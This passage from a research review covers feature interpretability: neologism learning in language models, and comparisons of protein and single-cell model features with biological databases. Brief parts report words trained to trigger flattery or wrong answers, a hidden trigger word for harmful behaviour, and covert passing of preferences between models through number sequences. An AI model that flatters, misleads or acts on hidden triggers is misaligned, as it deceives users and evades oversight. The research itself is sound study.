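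People could also learn a mixture, such as "bruised or photographed under a yellow lamp". To check for this, the supermarket could divide the photographs that activate the feature into groups that look alike, train staff on one group, and test them on another. Good results would suggest that the groups share a single pattern, while poor results would suggest a mixture, especially if a larger dictionary had separate features for the two groups.

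If people can't learn feature 212 from the examples at all, a second network could be trained on the same examples, and also on examples of random directions that are active equally often. If the network needed far fewer examples to learn feature 212 than to learn the random directions, the feature would be more likely to reflect a real pattern that people had missed. The comparison is needed because a feature is a fixed calculation, and a powerful enough network could learn even an arbitrary direction.

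Features in protein models can also be checked against protein structure. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, align the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a feature is active. If the regions have a consistent shape, they share a pattern, whether or not it has a name. Researchers can also leave a feature unlabelled while they investigate it. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) did this with features that helped predict protein properties but had no known function. It suggested that these features might be involved in unknown mechanisms and provided visualisations for people to study.

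## Coining new words for machine concepts

Researchers who leave a feature unlabelled still need a way to refer to it, and a number such as 212 is awkward to use in a sentence. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words, or *neologisms*, that both people and language models can use.

### The case for new words

"We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary" starts from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and so treats interpretability as a communication problem. It compares this to communication between speakers of two languages. For example, the Korean word *jeong* refers to an affection that develops only over time, so translating it as "affection" loses part of the meaning.

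A useful word also has to be at the right level of abstraction. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because they would hardly ever use it. The word "thing" applies to everything, so a listener learns almost nothing from it. Hewitt and colleagues think that a complete account of a network's arithmetic is similarly too detailed, while tests of its outputs alone are too coarse. They answer researchers who would prefer a full map of the network by pointing out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it.

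They also limit their proposal to concepts that people can learn with some help. One advantage of a word over a feature number is that people can combine it with other words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues also expect new words to reduce bias, so they put a subscript on *sentiment*. But a new word can encourage people to treat an abstraction as a real thing, which Gould saw in the treatment of *g*, the general intelligence factor.

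### The first three words

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by an embedding, a list of numbers. To add a word, researchers add one more list and train only those numbers. Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google.

The first word was about length. It replaced "ensure" in prompts that asked Gemma to ensure that an answer was, for example, between 600 and 1,000 words long. The training answers came from a stronger model, which revised them until they were the right length. On the test questions, Gemma never met the limits with the ordinary prompt but often did with the new word. Some of the extra length was padding, such as a troubleshooting section in a recipe for tiramisu.

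The second word was a request for variety. Hewitt and colleagues tested it on a game in which Gemma repeatedly guessed at a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten guesses. Gemma usually guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after a hundred guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses more varied and greatly improved its chances.

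Both of these words taught a human concept to a model, whereas the third was meant to teach humans one of the model's concepts. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated answers. They then used the new word in place of "good" in their requests. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Its lowest-rated answers were often refusals, so this refusal reflected a pattern in its ratings, but the researchers could also have found that pattern by reading those answers.

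### Training a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed this into a method with four steps:

1. **Add a word.** Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single". Everything else in the model stays fixed.
2. **Collect examples.** The researchers add a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to 700 questions. They pair answers that show the behaviour with the model's usual answers. The name "~short" is only for the researchers' convenience, because the model receives the embedding and not the letters.
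3. **Train the embedding.** Training adjusts the new word's numbers until the word makes the model prefer the first kind of answer.
4. **Ask what the word means.** The researchers ask the model for synonyms or a description, which they call *self-verbalization*.

For step 3, let Δ<sub>c</sub> be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and Δ<sub>r</sub> the same quantity for the rejected one. The loss is

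loss = −log *σ*(*β*(Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ<sub>r</sub>)) − log *σ*(*β*Δ<sub>c</sub>)

where *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The first term rewards the chosen answer for gaining on the rejected one. Training could achieve this by making both answers less likely, which happened in early experiments and led to garbled text. The second term discourages this by rewarding a rise in the chosen answer's own probability.

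To get a description of each new word, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B twelve questions about it and had a larger model condense the replies into one instruction. A description can be plausible and still be wrong, so they tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. A description passes this *plug-in evaluation* if it causes the same behaviour as the word. The table gives the results, where 0% means no change from the model's usual answers and 100% means the behaviour was as strong as in the training examples.

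| Trained behaviour | New word | Description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The words worked well, and so did most of the descriptions, even though nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. But a description can pass the test without being accurate. The examples of wrong answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect, while Gemma's description called for random words, strings of characters and unhelpful replies. Such replies are certainly wrong, which is probably why the description scored 127%.

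Another problem is that the synonyms can reflect a new word's starting embedding more than its training. For the word trained on frequent use of "like", Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", but that word's embedding had started as a copy of the one for "single". The word for wrong answers started from the same embedding, and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini".

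*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) tested the method on another model, Mistral 7B. The new word for short answers scored 95.5%, about the same as a plain English instruction. The new word for answers suited to children scored 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for the instruction, and only 23.4% when combined with the word for short answers. A new word may therefore have little advantage for behaviour that people can already describe. When asked about the word for children's answers, Mistral sometimes produced other made-up words, such as "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word.

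### A "lack" answer

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers. Its output falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "zero", "void" and "lack".

When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, without using the trained word, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" seemed to have little to do with single sentences. Its recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The trained word had a stronger effect, reducing the average to about two sentences.

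They then tried "lack" on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. The trained embedding would have been useless there because it works only in Gemma, but asking for synonyms had given the researchers an English word that worked on both models. They call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that seems unrelated to human readers but causes the same behaviour in machines.

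It is unclear how alien this use of "lack" is. The researchers relied on their own sense of the word, and some people might well guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out. Other odd requests also shortened Gemma's answers. In a later experiment, Gemma suggested different synonyms for a coined word for one-sentence answers. Asking for a "text" answer gave an average of 17.7 sentences, and a "declaration" answer gave 21.5. Asking for a "record" answer had no effect, at 42.8, so an odd noun is not always enough. Testing fifty random nouns would show how unusual "lack" is. Google developed both models, so a test on another company's model would also give better evidence that machines in general share the synonym.

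### From naming to discovery

In nearly all these experiments, people chose the behaviour and supplied the examples, so the new words named concepts they already had. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to discovery with one word, which they trained on answers to which Gemini gave a higher probability than to a reference answer. They didn't have to know what those answers had in common. Using the word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. They trained it together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers, and could ask for any combination. Anyone who worked out what the high-probability answers share would learn something the researchers had not put in.

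To coin a word for an unsupervised feature, researchers could start with a feature that reappears across training runs. They could have the model answer the same questions with and without the feature steered upwards, then train a new word on the difference between the answers. They would need to check that steering had not garbled the text, or the word might come to mean "garbled". The word should also activate the feature on new questions. Researchers should train a second word on a random direction, because if the model describes that word just as confidently, its descriptions are poor evidence of what a word means. The supermarket's network has no vocabulary, so a word for feature 212 would require a model that handles both photographs and text.

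Several papers from 2026 provide parts of this procedure, but none coins a word for an unsupervised feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates texts that express a given direction inside a model, including the directions of sparse autoencoder features. These texts could serve as the examples.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model to explain it. On 1,000 features with good existing labels, the best version's explanations matched the labels 56% of the time. Because the model learns from such labels, it explains features in familiar terms. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ties features even more closely to existing vocabulary by training them to lie near the embeddings of existing words and naming each after the nearest one. In most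 layers of a small GPT-2, about 90% of features had a close match. This makes familiar concepts easy to name, but it pulls unfamiliar ones towards existing words.

An embedding far from every existing word doesn't necessarily represent a new concept. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained a token to combine two instructions. The token just meant "and", but its embedding wasn't close to any word, partly because training had pushed it away from the other new tokens.

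An experiment in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) comes closest to discovery. The researchers instructed a language model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. Training on such numbers can pass the preference to another model, even though people see nothing about animals in them. The researchers trained 128 new embeddings to predict the numbers, then asked the model to describe those embeddings in words. The description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven methods that searched for a description without the embeddings never did.

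Hu and colleagues also measure how well a description predicts the original data, which is a better test than plug-in evaluation. The prediction error was 0.523 with no description, 0.437 with the recovered descriptions and 0.410 with the original instructions, so the recovered descriptions gave about three quarters of the improvement that the original instructions did. An unfamiliar pattern would have no original instruction to compare with, but researchers could use the trained embeddings instead. If the embeddings predicted the data much better than any description did, the descriptions would be leaving something out. In this experiment, a person had specified the pattern in plain English, so a good description was bound to exist.

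### Can a word explain anything if only a model understands it?

A new word's embedding is a list of numbers, like a feature's direction. If only the model can use the word, researchers may seem to have exchanged one thing they don't understand for another. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that effectively can't be translated into human ones, and points out that it is unclear how interpretability research could proceed if researchers couldn't understand most of a model's concepts.

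Hewitt and colleagues would reply that words get their meaning from the contexts in which people use them, and that a new word succeeds if it lets people communicate something useful. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) provides some support for this. Berthon and colleagues gave language models three worked examples of XOR, an operation that compares two binary digits and returns 1 if they differ. Adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy more than adding a description of the operation. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the word nor a description helped. "XOR" is about fifteen times as common as "XNOR" in recent writing, which suggests that a word can convey more than its definition once a model has seen it used often. Berthon and colleagues also trained new words for separate skills and found that models could combine them without further training.

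But these results are about how models respond to new words. People can use a word to control a model without understanding the word, just as somebody can use the "eco" setting on a washing machine for years without knowing what it changes. They would understand the setting better if they could predict its effect on the next load. To test whether people understand a new word, researchers could adapt the sorting test for feature 212 by having people sort answers of similar length written with and without the word. The experiments on neologisms used word counts and language-model judges, so they didn't measure whether people could do this.

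In most of this work, the model can read the new word but cannot write it. People might learn faster if the model could use the word too. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, let the model write the word by giving it a second list of numbers, for output. They trained the word on questions such as whether a text contains the concept and which of two texts contains more of it. They wanted to hide harmful behaviour behind a word that users cannot type, but the same training would let a learner guess whether the word applies to a new case and have the model correct the guess.

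## Comparing protein-model features with databases of known biology

Before coining a word for a feature, researchers should check whether the pattern already has a name. Biologists are well placed to do this because they have spent decades recording what proteins do and which parts of each protein are responsible. Natural proteins are also a promising place to look for unfamiliar concepts because, unlike text, their sequences have no human authors.

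Most of the studies below use ESM-2, a predecessor of Biohub's protein language model ESMC. Both models learned by filling in hidden amino acids, and ESM-2's training hid about 15% of each sequence. ESM-2 computes an activation for every residue (amino acid in the chain). The smallest version has 8 million weights, six layers and 320 numbers in each activation.

Researchers usually compare the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, where expert reviewers mark parts of each protein. An annotation may cover a single residue that binds zinc or a whole *domain*, a section of the chain that folds into a compact unit and may be hundreds of residues long. ESM-2 learned from sequences without annotations, so if one of its features fires mainly at marked zinc-binding sites, the model has probably picked up a pattern that biologists found by other means.

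### How InterPLM scores a match

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), later published in Nature Methods, describes a matching method that later studies have adapted. Simon and Zou trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on each layer of the smallest ESM-2 model, then compared every feature with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts on 50,000 proteins. To decide where a feature was active, they rescaled its activations to a maximum of 1, tried five cut-offs between 0 and 0.8, and kept the one with the highest F1 score.

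They measured precision by residue but recall by domain, because a feature can identify a domain while firing on only a few of its residues. For example, one feature fires on two residues in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It fired in all 45 of these domains in the test proteins and nowhere else, so its precision was perfect. But each domain is hundreds of residues long, so the feature covered only 1.1% of the residues, and ordinary recall would give it an F1 of 0.02. If finding any part of a domain counts as finding the domain, its recall is 45 out of 45 and its F1 is 1.

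The threshold for counting a feature as matched is generous, an F1 above 0.5. A feature that fires somewhere in every annotated domain needs a precision of just over one third, so almost two thirds of the residues on which it fires could lie outside the annotation. For example, three features matched the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients. One had an F1 of 0.998 and responded to little else. The other two, at 0.79 and 0.61, also responded to barrels in other kinds of protein. Someone who read only the labels would miss this difference.

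With 433 concepts and five cut-offs, each layer involves about 22 million comparisons, so some features would match a concept by chance. Simon and Zou therefore required a feature-concept pair to pass on one half of the proteins and again on the other half.

### Trained, scrambled and larger networks

Simon and Zou applied the same test to ESM-2's neurons and to a copy of the network with shuffled weights. The table gives the highest count for any layer.

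| | Matched features or neurons | Swiss-Prot concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features of the shuffled network | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. *From conservation scores to language models*, a later review, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2, which may reflect changes made before publication.

Each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons, so the raw number of matches exaggerates the difference between them. About 25% of the features matched a known concept in the best layer, compared with 14% of the neurons. The features did cover far more concepts, which Simon and Zou take as strong evidence of superposition. But their "neurons" are the 320 components of the residual stream activation, so the comparison is not evidence for or against the claim that neurons in MLP blocks are easy to interpret.

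The shuffled network is the more informative control. It produced hundreds of features for single kinds of amino acid, but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Unlike the description scores that Heap and colleagues studied, the database comparison distinguished the trained network from a random one. A random network can preserve the identity of an amino acid because that is its input, but a network must learn to combine information from many residues in the particular way needed to mark a binding site. A match is therefore good evidence that training produced the feature. The control doesn't support the same conclusion about unmatched features, because a shuffled network produces those too.

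Features from larger models match more of the database. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) compared the smallest ESM-2 with a version that has 3 billion weights and supplies the input to ESMFold, a program that predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes. They used two types of autoencoder on each model, all with 20,480 features. The ranges below cover both types.

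| Kind of concept | Number tested | Matched, 8 million weights | Matched, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 50–72 | 193–195 |
| Regions | 55 | 10–13 | 19–20 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 2–3 | 5–6 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| All kinds | 476 | 72–95 | 233 |

Because the dictionaries were the same size, the improvement probably comes from the model. Most of the improvement is in domains, and even the larger model matched few short motifs. Match rates also depend on the autoencoder and the list of concepts. For the same small model, Simon and Zou matched up to 143 of 433 concepts, while Parsan and colleagues matched at most 95 of 476.

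Across all six layers, fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest are *unmatched features*, which match no annotation in the databases consulted. Simon and Zou hope that some of them correspond to motifs biologists have overlooked. There are also more ordinary explanations, each with known cases.

### Missing entries

Databases are incomplete, and the scoring treats every missing annotation as an error by the feature. Suppose a feature fires on exactly one residue in each of 100 domains of the same type, but reviewers have annotated only 30 of those domains. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46 and it counts as unmatched even though nothing is wrong with it.

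Simon and Zou found gaps by looking at proteins where a matched feature fired without an annotation. One feature marks a single residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the annotation. InterPro, which combines several protein databases, lists a Nudix motif in that protein, so the Swiss-Prot entry was probably incomplete. Simon and Zou used another feature to find missing labels for the peptidase S1 domain, which other databases had already identified in the same proteins.

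Silberg and colleagues automated this search and extended it to more than 20 sources of annotations. They found at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by their three-dimensional shape. Finding them helps people who use the database, but they are new examples of known concepts, since a feature could reveal a missing entry only because it already matched the existing ones.

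Sometimes the database lacks the whole category. Simon and Zou grouped features by the similarity of their directions and found a cluster that responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. The cluster had no Swiss-Prot label, although biologists know this class of enzymes well. A related feature fired next to the places where one of these enzymes binds a sugar compound and magnesium. Most other proteins that activated it had no annotated binding sites, so Simon and Zou proposed the corresponding positions as candidates, which still need checking.

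Another feature with no counterpart in Swiss-Prot responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, also an established structure, in which the chain coils into a regular column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the structure when Simon and Zou had the model describe a sample of 1,200 features. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on new proteins, and the median correlation with the real strengths was 0.72. The descriptions were about as accurate for features that didn't match Swiss-Prot as for those that did. This suggests that many unmatched features involve familiar biology, although Claude also saw the database's notes on the new proteins and could have relied on recognising their families.

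### Finer divisions of known classes

A feature may track part of something that biologists have named only as a whole. For example, Simon and Zou found three features that fired on slightly different places around the reaction site of kinases, which are enzymes that attach phosphate to other molecules.

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) give a clearer example in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*. Four features matched the same InterPro label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". On one protein, the first fired at both ends of a helix-rich region, the second in its middle, the third on the links between that region and the next, and the fourth on the next region itself. When the features fired on the same protein, their activations usually did not overlap.

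Biologists may already know of such a division even if it is missing from the database. According to Setlur and colleagues, Silberg and colleagues searched the literature with help from a language model for more specific descriptions of eight features, and found them for six.

The autoencoder may also cause a division, since larger dictionaries tend to split features. Researchers could check whether the four features still appear in dictionaries of other sizes and look for proteins that contain one of the parts without the others.

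### Memorised families

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor form a family, and a model may simply learn to recognise the family. *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, reports that many of ESM-2's features fire strongly only on specific families. The features found in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) most often tracked protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*.

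Features that fire on a protein family are difficult to interpret because related proteins have so much in common. A feature that fires on forty related enzymes may track their shape, the reaction they carry out, or an inherited stretch of sequence that no longer does anything. To separate these possibilities, researchers need unrelated proteins that share one of these properties but not the others.

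Setlur and colleagues grouped Swiss-Prot sequences that were at least 30% identical and used at most one protein from each group to keep large families from dominating. Hu and colleagues tested whether ESMC's features generalize across enzyme classes. They removed one of 60 classes at a time, trained a simple classifier on the features of the rest, and had it assign each removed enzyme to one of seven broad reaction types. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used short sequence fragments and 14.3% for guessing.

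The features therefore contain more than a list of the classes in the training data. But enzymes in different classes can still be related, so some of the success may come from recognising distant relatives. The result also comes from thousands of features used together, so it doesn't show which of them generalise.

### Geometric patterns

Setlur and colleagues looked for features that respond to the shape of the chain. They described each residue's surroundings with 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists and how many other residues lie nearby, together with their rough chemical composition. For each feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where it would fire. To test whether the classifier's score was better than chance, they repeated the scoring 100 times, each time shuffling which residues the feature fired on within each protein.

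This kind of annotation suits unfamiliar features because it describes a pattern in measurements, whether or not anyone has named that pattern. The researchers still chose the measurements, so they would miss a pattern that depends on something else.

The table shows how many features in the fourth layer of the smallest ESM-2 had a statistically significant association with each kind of annotation.

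| Kind of annotation | Features with a significant association |
|---|---|
| InterPro labels on individual residues | 61.5% |
| Short sequence motifs | 77.6% |
| Position in the chain | 79.2% |
| Local geometry | 92.8% |
| Any of the methods | 93.5% |

On this count, only 6.5% of features are unmatched, whereas InterPLM left more than 80% unmatched in dictionaries of the same size for the same model. Most of the difference comes from how closely a feature must agree with a known property to count as matched. Here the association only has to be statistically significant, meaning stronger than expected by chance. Position in the chain passes this test for 79.2% of features, but few people would accept "near the start of the protein" as an explanation of most of them.

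The strength of the associations is more informative. Setlur and colleagues measured it with a score from 0 to 1, on which guessing gets about 0.01 because a typical feature is active on only about 1% of residues. On new proteins, 82% of the geometric annotations in this layer scored below 0.3, 12% scored between 0.3 and 0.6, and 6% scored higher. So geometry describes a minority of features well and the rest only weakly. A claim that some percentage of features are unmatched is hard to interpret unless it specifies the databases and threshold used.

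Setlur and colleagues took most of the shapes from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. They acknowledge that this could make the argument circular, and they checked a few cases against structures determined by experiment. AlphaFold and ESM-2 both learn from patterns that evolution has left in sequences, so they could agree because they make the same mistakes.

If a geometric pattern is a reusable concept, it should also appear in proteins that nobody has studied. Metagenomic proteins provide a test, since researchers know most of them only from DNA collected in places such as soil and seawater. Silberg and colleagues found that 615 of their 10,240 features fired on regions with a consistent shape in unannotated metagenomic proteins. This let them link at least 8,077 of these proteins to ones with a known structure or function. Setlur and colleagues applied classifiers they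 had trained on Swiss-Prot proteins to metagenomic ones. In the fourth layer, 376 features had a median score above 0.5.

In both sets of proteins, one of these features fired on two twisted, sheet-like stretches of chain connected by a turn. People can describe this pattern in a phrase, but the databases have no entry for it. The consistent shape does not show that the region has a function, because unrelated proteins with different jobs often contain similar pieces.

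Setlur and colleagues also tested whether the model uses such features. ESM-2 can predict which residues touch when the chain folds. One feature's geometric description depended mainly on how far apart neighbouring residues were along the chain. Ablating this feature changed the predicted contacts between residues at intermediate distances along the chain, and stronger ablation had a larger effect. In a test of 200 features, many ablations shifted the relevant measurement more than ablating comparable features did. These features therefore affect the model's predictions, though the experiment did not test real proteins.

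### Artefacts of the input or the method

Some unmatched features reflect only the input to the analysis. For example, features for single amino acids appear in Simon and Zou's shuffled network without any learning. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) reports about 400 similar features in a trained model, each firing almost exclusively on one kind of amino acid.

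Their study also shows why the unmatched features can't all be counted as discoveries. They trained an autoencoder with 40,960 features on a mid-sized ESM-2, and 6,421 of the features fired on compact stretches of 5 to 30 residues, about the length of a functional motif. Only 146 features matched a motif in ELM, a database of short motifs confirmed by experiment, but ELM contained only about 350 motifs at the time, of which 270 had enough data to test. Hou and colleagues had also added a term to the training loss that rewards a feature for having similar strengths on nearby residues. This improved detection of known motifs, raising the median AUC for each motif's best feature from 0.80 to 0.88, but it also makes compact stretches more likely whether or not they have a function.

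A match can also mislead. One of their features matched 17 different motifs, all located at the end of the chain, so comparing features with annotations one pair at a time would give it 17 labels. The feature fired on 96% of proteins with a known motif there and on 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so it doesn't simply mark the end of the chain, but it doesn't correspond to any single motif either.

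### Laboratory tests of unmatched features

As of December 2026, searches had found no laboratory experiments showing that an unmatched protein feature represents new biology, though several studies come close in some respects.

Some comparisons link a model's features to a protein whose role biologists have recently worked out. One example is TMEM65, the sodium and calcium exchanger in Biohub's ESM Atlas. In another, *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) trained a chat model to predict protein structures from ESMC's activations. Its internal representations picked out a residue in the human protein TMEM68 that biologists had recently found to be important for the protein's function. In both cases, the experiments support how the model represents the protein, but they did not start from a feature that had no match in the databases.

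Other studies use deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes thousands of versions of a protein, each with a small change, and measures how well each one works. In *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, researchers counted the positions at which a mutation silenced a feature. The more positions there were, the more function the protein lost in the laboratory. This is good evidence that the features track something real, but the researchers had chosen features that matched annotations.

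Hou and colleagues compared their features with 177 of these datasets without requiring a match. The strength of one feature had a median correlation of 0.36 with how much mutations at each position mattered. They chose this feature as the best of 40,960, which inflates the correlation somewhat, and a position can matter for many reasons. They also selected 1,404 features using measurements of how stably proteins fold. On proteins unlike those used for the selection, predictions from these features had a median correlation of 0.61 with the measurements, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2's own predictions across the whole dataset. They then designed proteins to be more stable but tested the designs only by computer.

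*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga, 2026) comes closest to proposing something new. Murakami and colleagues trained ESM-2 further to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, unfold. They decomposed the model's activations and looked for the features that contributed most to the prediction. Some of these features fired on residues already known to stabilise nanobodies, such as those that form chemical bridges within the chain. Others pointed to residues not previously identified as stabilising. For selected residues, they simulated the effect of replacing one amino acid with another, and the results supported the idea that these residues stabilise the nanobody. A laboratory could test this by making the altered nanobodies and heating them.

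*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that steering features raised an enzyme's predicted activity, which may differ from its measured activity. In laboratory tests by Biohub (2026), between 36% and 88% of its compact designed proteins bound their targets. Biohub made these designs with its structure-prediction model, and the experiments did not test the meaning of any feature.

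There are many candidates. In the Benchling interview, Sal Candido said that the ESM Atlas groups the gene-editing system CRISPR with several new systems and with Fanzor, a more recently discovered editor from organisms with complex cells. Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins in the Atlas that may be enzymes. But they found these by searching existing domain labels for enzyme-related words, so the list would omit a protein whose only notable property was an unmatched feature.

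Biologists could test an unmatched feature that fires on a single residue in several unrelated enzymes. In each enzyme, they could replace that residue and, for comparison, an equally conserved one. If replacing the first residue did more damage, the feature would reflect something that conservation alone does not explain. Where laboratories have already measured the effects of mutations in an enzyme, biologists could make this comparison from existing data. They would still have to work out what the residue does and search the literature by hand, since a gap in a database is weak evidence that its role is unknown.

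## Genome and cell models: what perturbation tests say about unmatched features

Biologists have turned down thousands of genes, one at a time, in living cells and recorded how the other genes responded. Researchers who study cell models can therefore compare a feature with these results as well as with databases.

### An atlas of two cell models

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes but uses some much more than others. A gene's *expression* is how actively a cell uses it, and laboratories can measure the expression of thousands of genes in a single cell. Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on such measurements from millions of cells. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked from most to least active relative to each gene's usual level, while scGPT receives the expression values themselves. Both learn to predict part of their input from the rest and compute an activation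 for every gene in the cell.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a separate TopK autoencoder on every layer of both models.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers in each activation | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features in each layer's dictionary | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Active features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
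| Annotated features | 52.4% | 31.0% |
| Cells used | 2,000 from one leukaemia cell line | 3,000 from immune tissue, kidney and lung |

The totals mostly reflect the chosen dictionary size. The eighteen dictionaries have 4,608 features each, or 82,944 in all, and only 419 of these were never active. The paper's claim that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts is therefore too strong, since larger dictionaries would probably have given a larger number, and dictionaries for different layers may contain features for the same concept.

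To annotate a feature, Kendiukhov listed the 20 genes on which it was strongest and checked whether unusually many of them belonged to the same group in any of five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome list the genes involved in particular processes. STRING lists proteins that interact. TRRUST lists *transcription factors*, which are proteins that turn genes up or down, and the genes each one controls.

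Suppose 200 of 10,000 genes are involved in cell division. Twenty genes chosen at random would include 0.4 of them on average. If five of a feature's 20 genes are among the 200, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 4 in 100,000 that chance would produce an overlap at least that large. Kendiukhov made very many comparisons, so he also adjusted the threshold to the point where only about 5% of the reported matches should be false.

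This is a loose standard. In the example, 15 of the 20 genes have no known role in cell division, but the feature still counts as annotated. An annotated Geneformer feature matched about eight groups on average, so it can have several plausible names. The atlas describes feature 3717 in the first layer as a stage of the cell cycle, while *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) calls it DNA repair.

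The unannotated features could lack a match for any of the reasons that apply to protein features, such as gaps in the databases. A list of 20 genes can also be too short to reveal a match. Kendiukhov suggests that the lower rate for scGPT may come from the way it receives expression values, but he also used different cells for the two models, which could also explain the difference.

### "Novel" features are mostly familiar

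For each layer of Geneformer, Kendiukhov used singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to find the 50 main axes along which the activations vary. In the atlas, he counted a feature as "novel" unless its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of these axes. By this measure, 99.8% of the features are novel, which does not mean that they represent new biology.

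The directions in his dictionaries are nearly perpendicular to one another, so only a few can lie close to any one axis. With 50 axes and 4,608 features, almost every feature would have counted as "novel" whatever the model had learned. More than half of the novel features (43,214 of 82,336) also match a database. The result is a good reason not to rely on the main axes alone, but it isn't evidence of unfamiliar concepts.

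*Causal Circuit Tracing* uses "novel" differently, for 29,864 links between features whose processes are not connected in its reference list of known biology. One of its leading examples links the organisation of the Golgi apparatus to stress in the endoplasmic reticulum. Few biologists would be surprised by this link, because cells pass newly made proteins from the endoplasmic reticulum to the Golgi apparatus.

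### Do unannotated features keep familiar company?

Kendiukhov applied two tests to the unannotated features in four of Geneformer's layers. The first was a search for groups of features with similar lists of 20 genes. If several features pick out the same unnamed set of genes, that is some evidence that the genes belong together. Only 2–3% of the features formed such clusters, and some of the clusters were familiar, such as one for ribosomal proteins.

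The second test asked whether unannotated features are active at the same time as annotated ones. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two features are active together with how often this would happen if they were unrelated:

PMI(*i*, *j*) = log<sub>2</sub> [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))]

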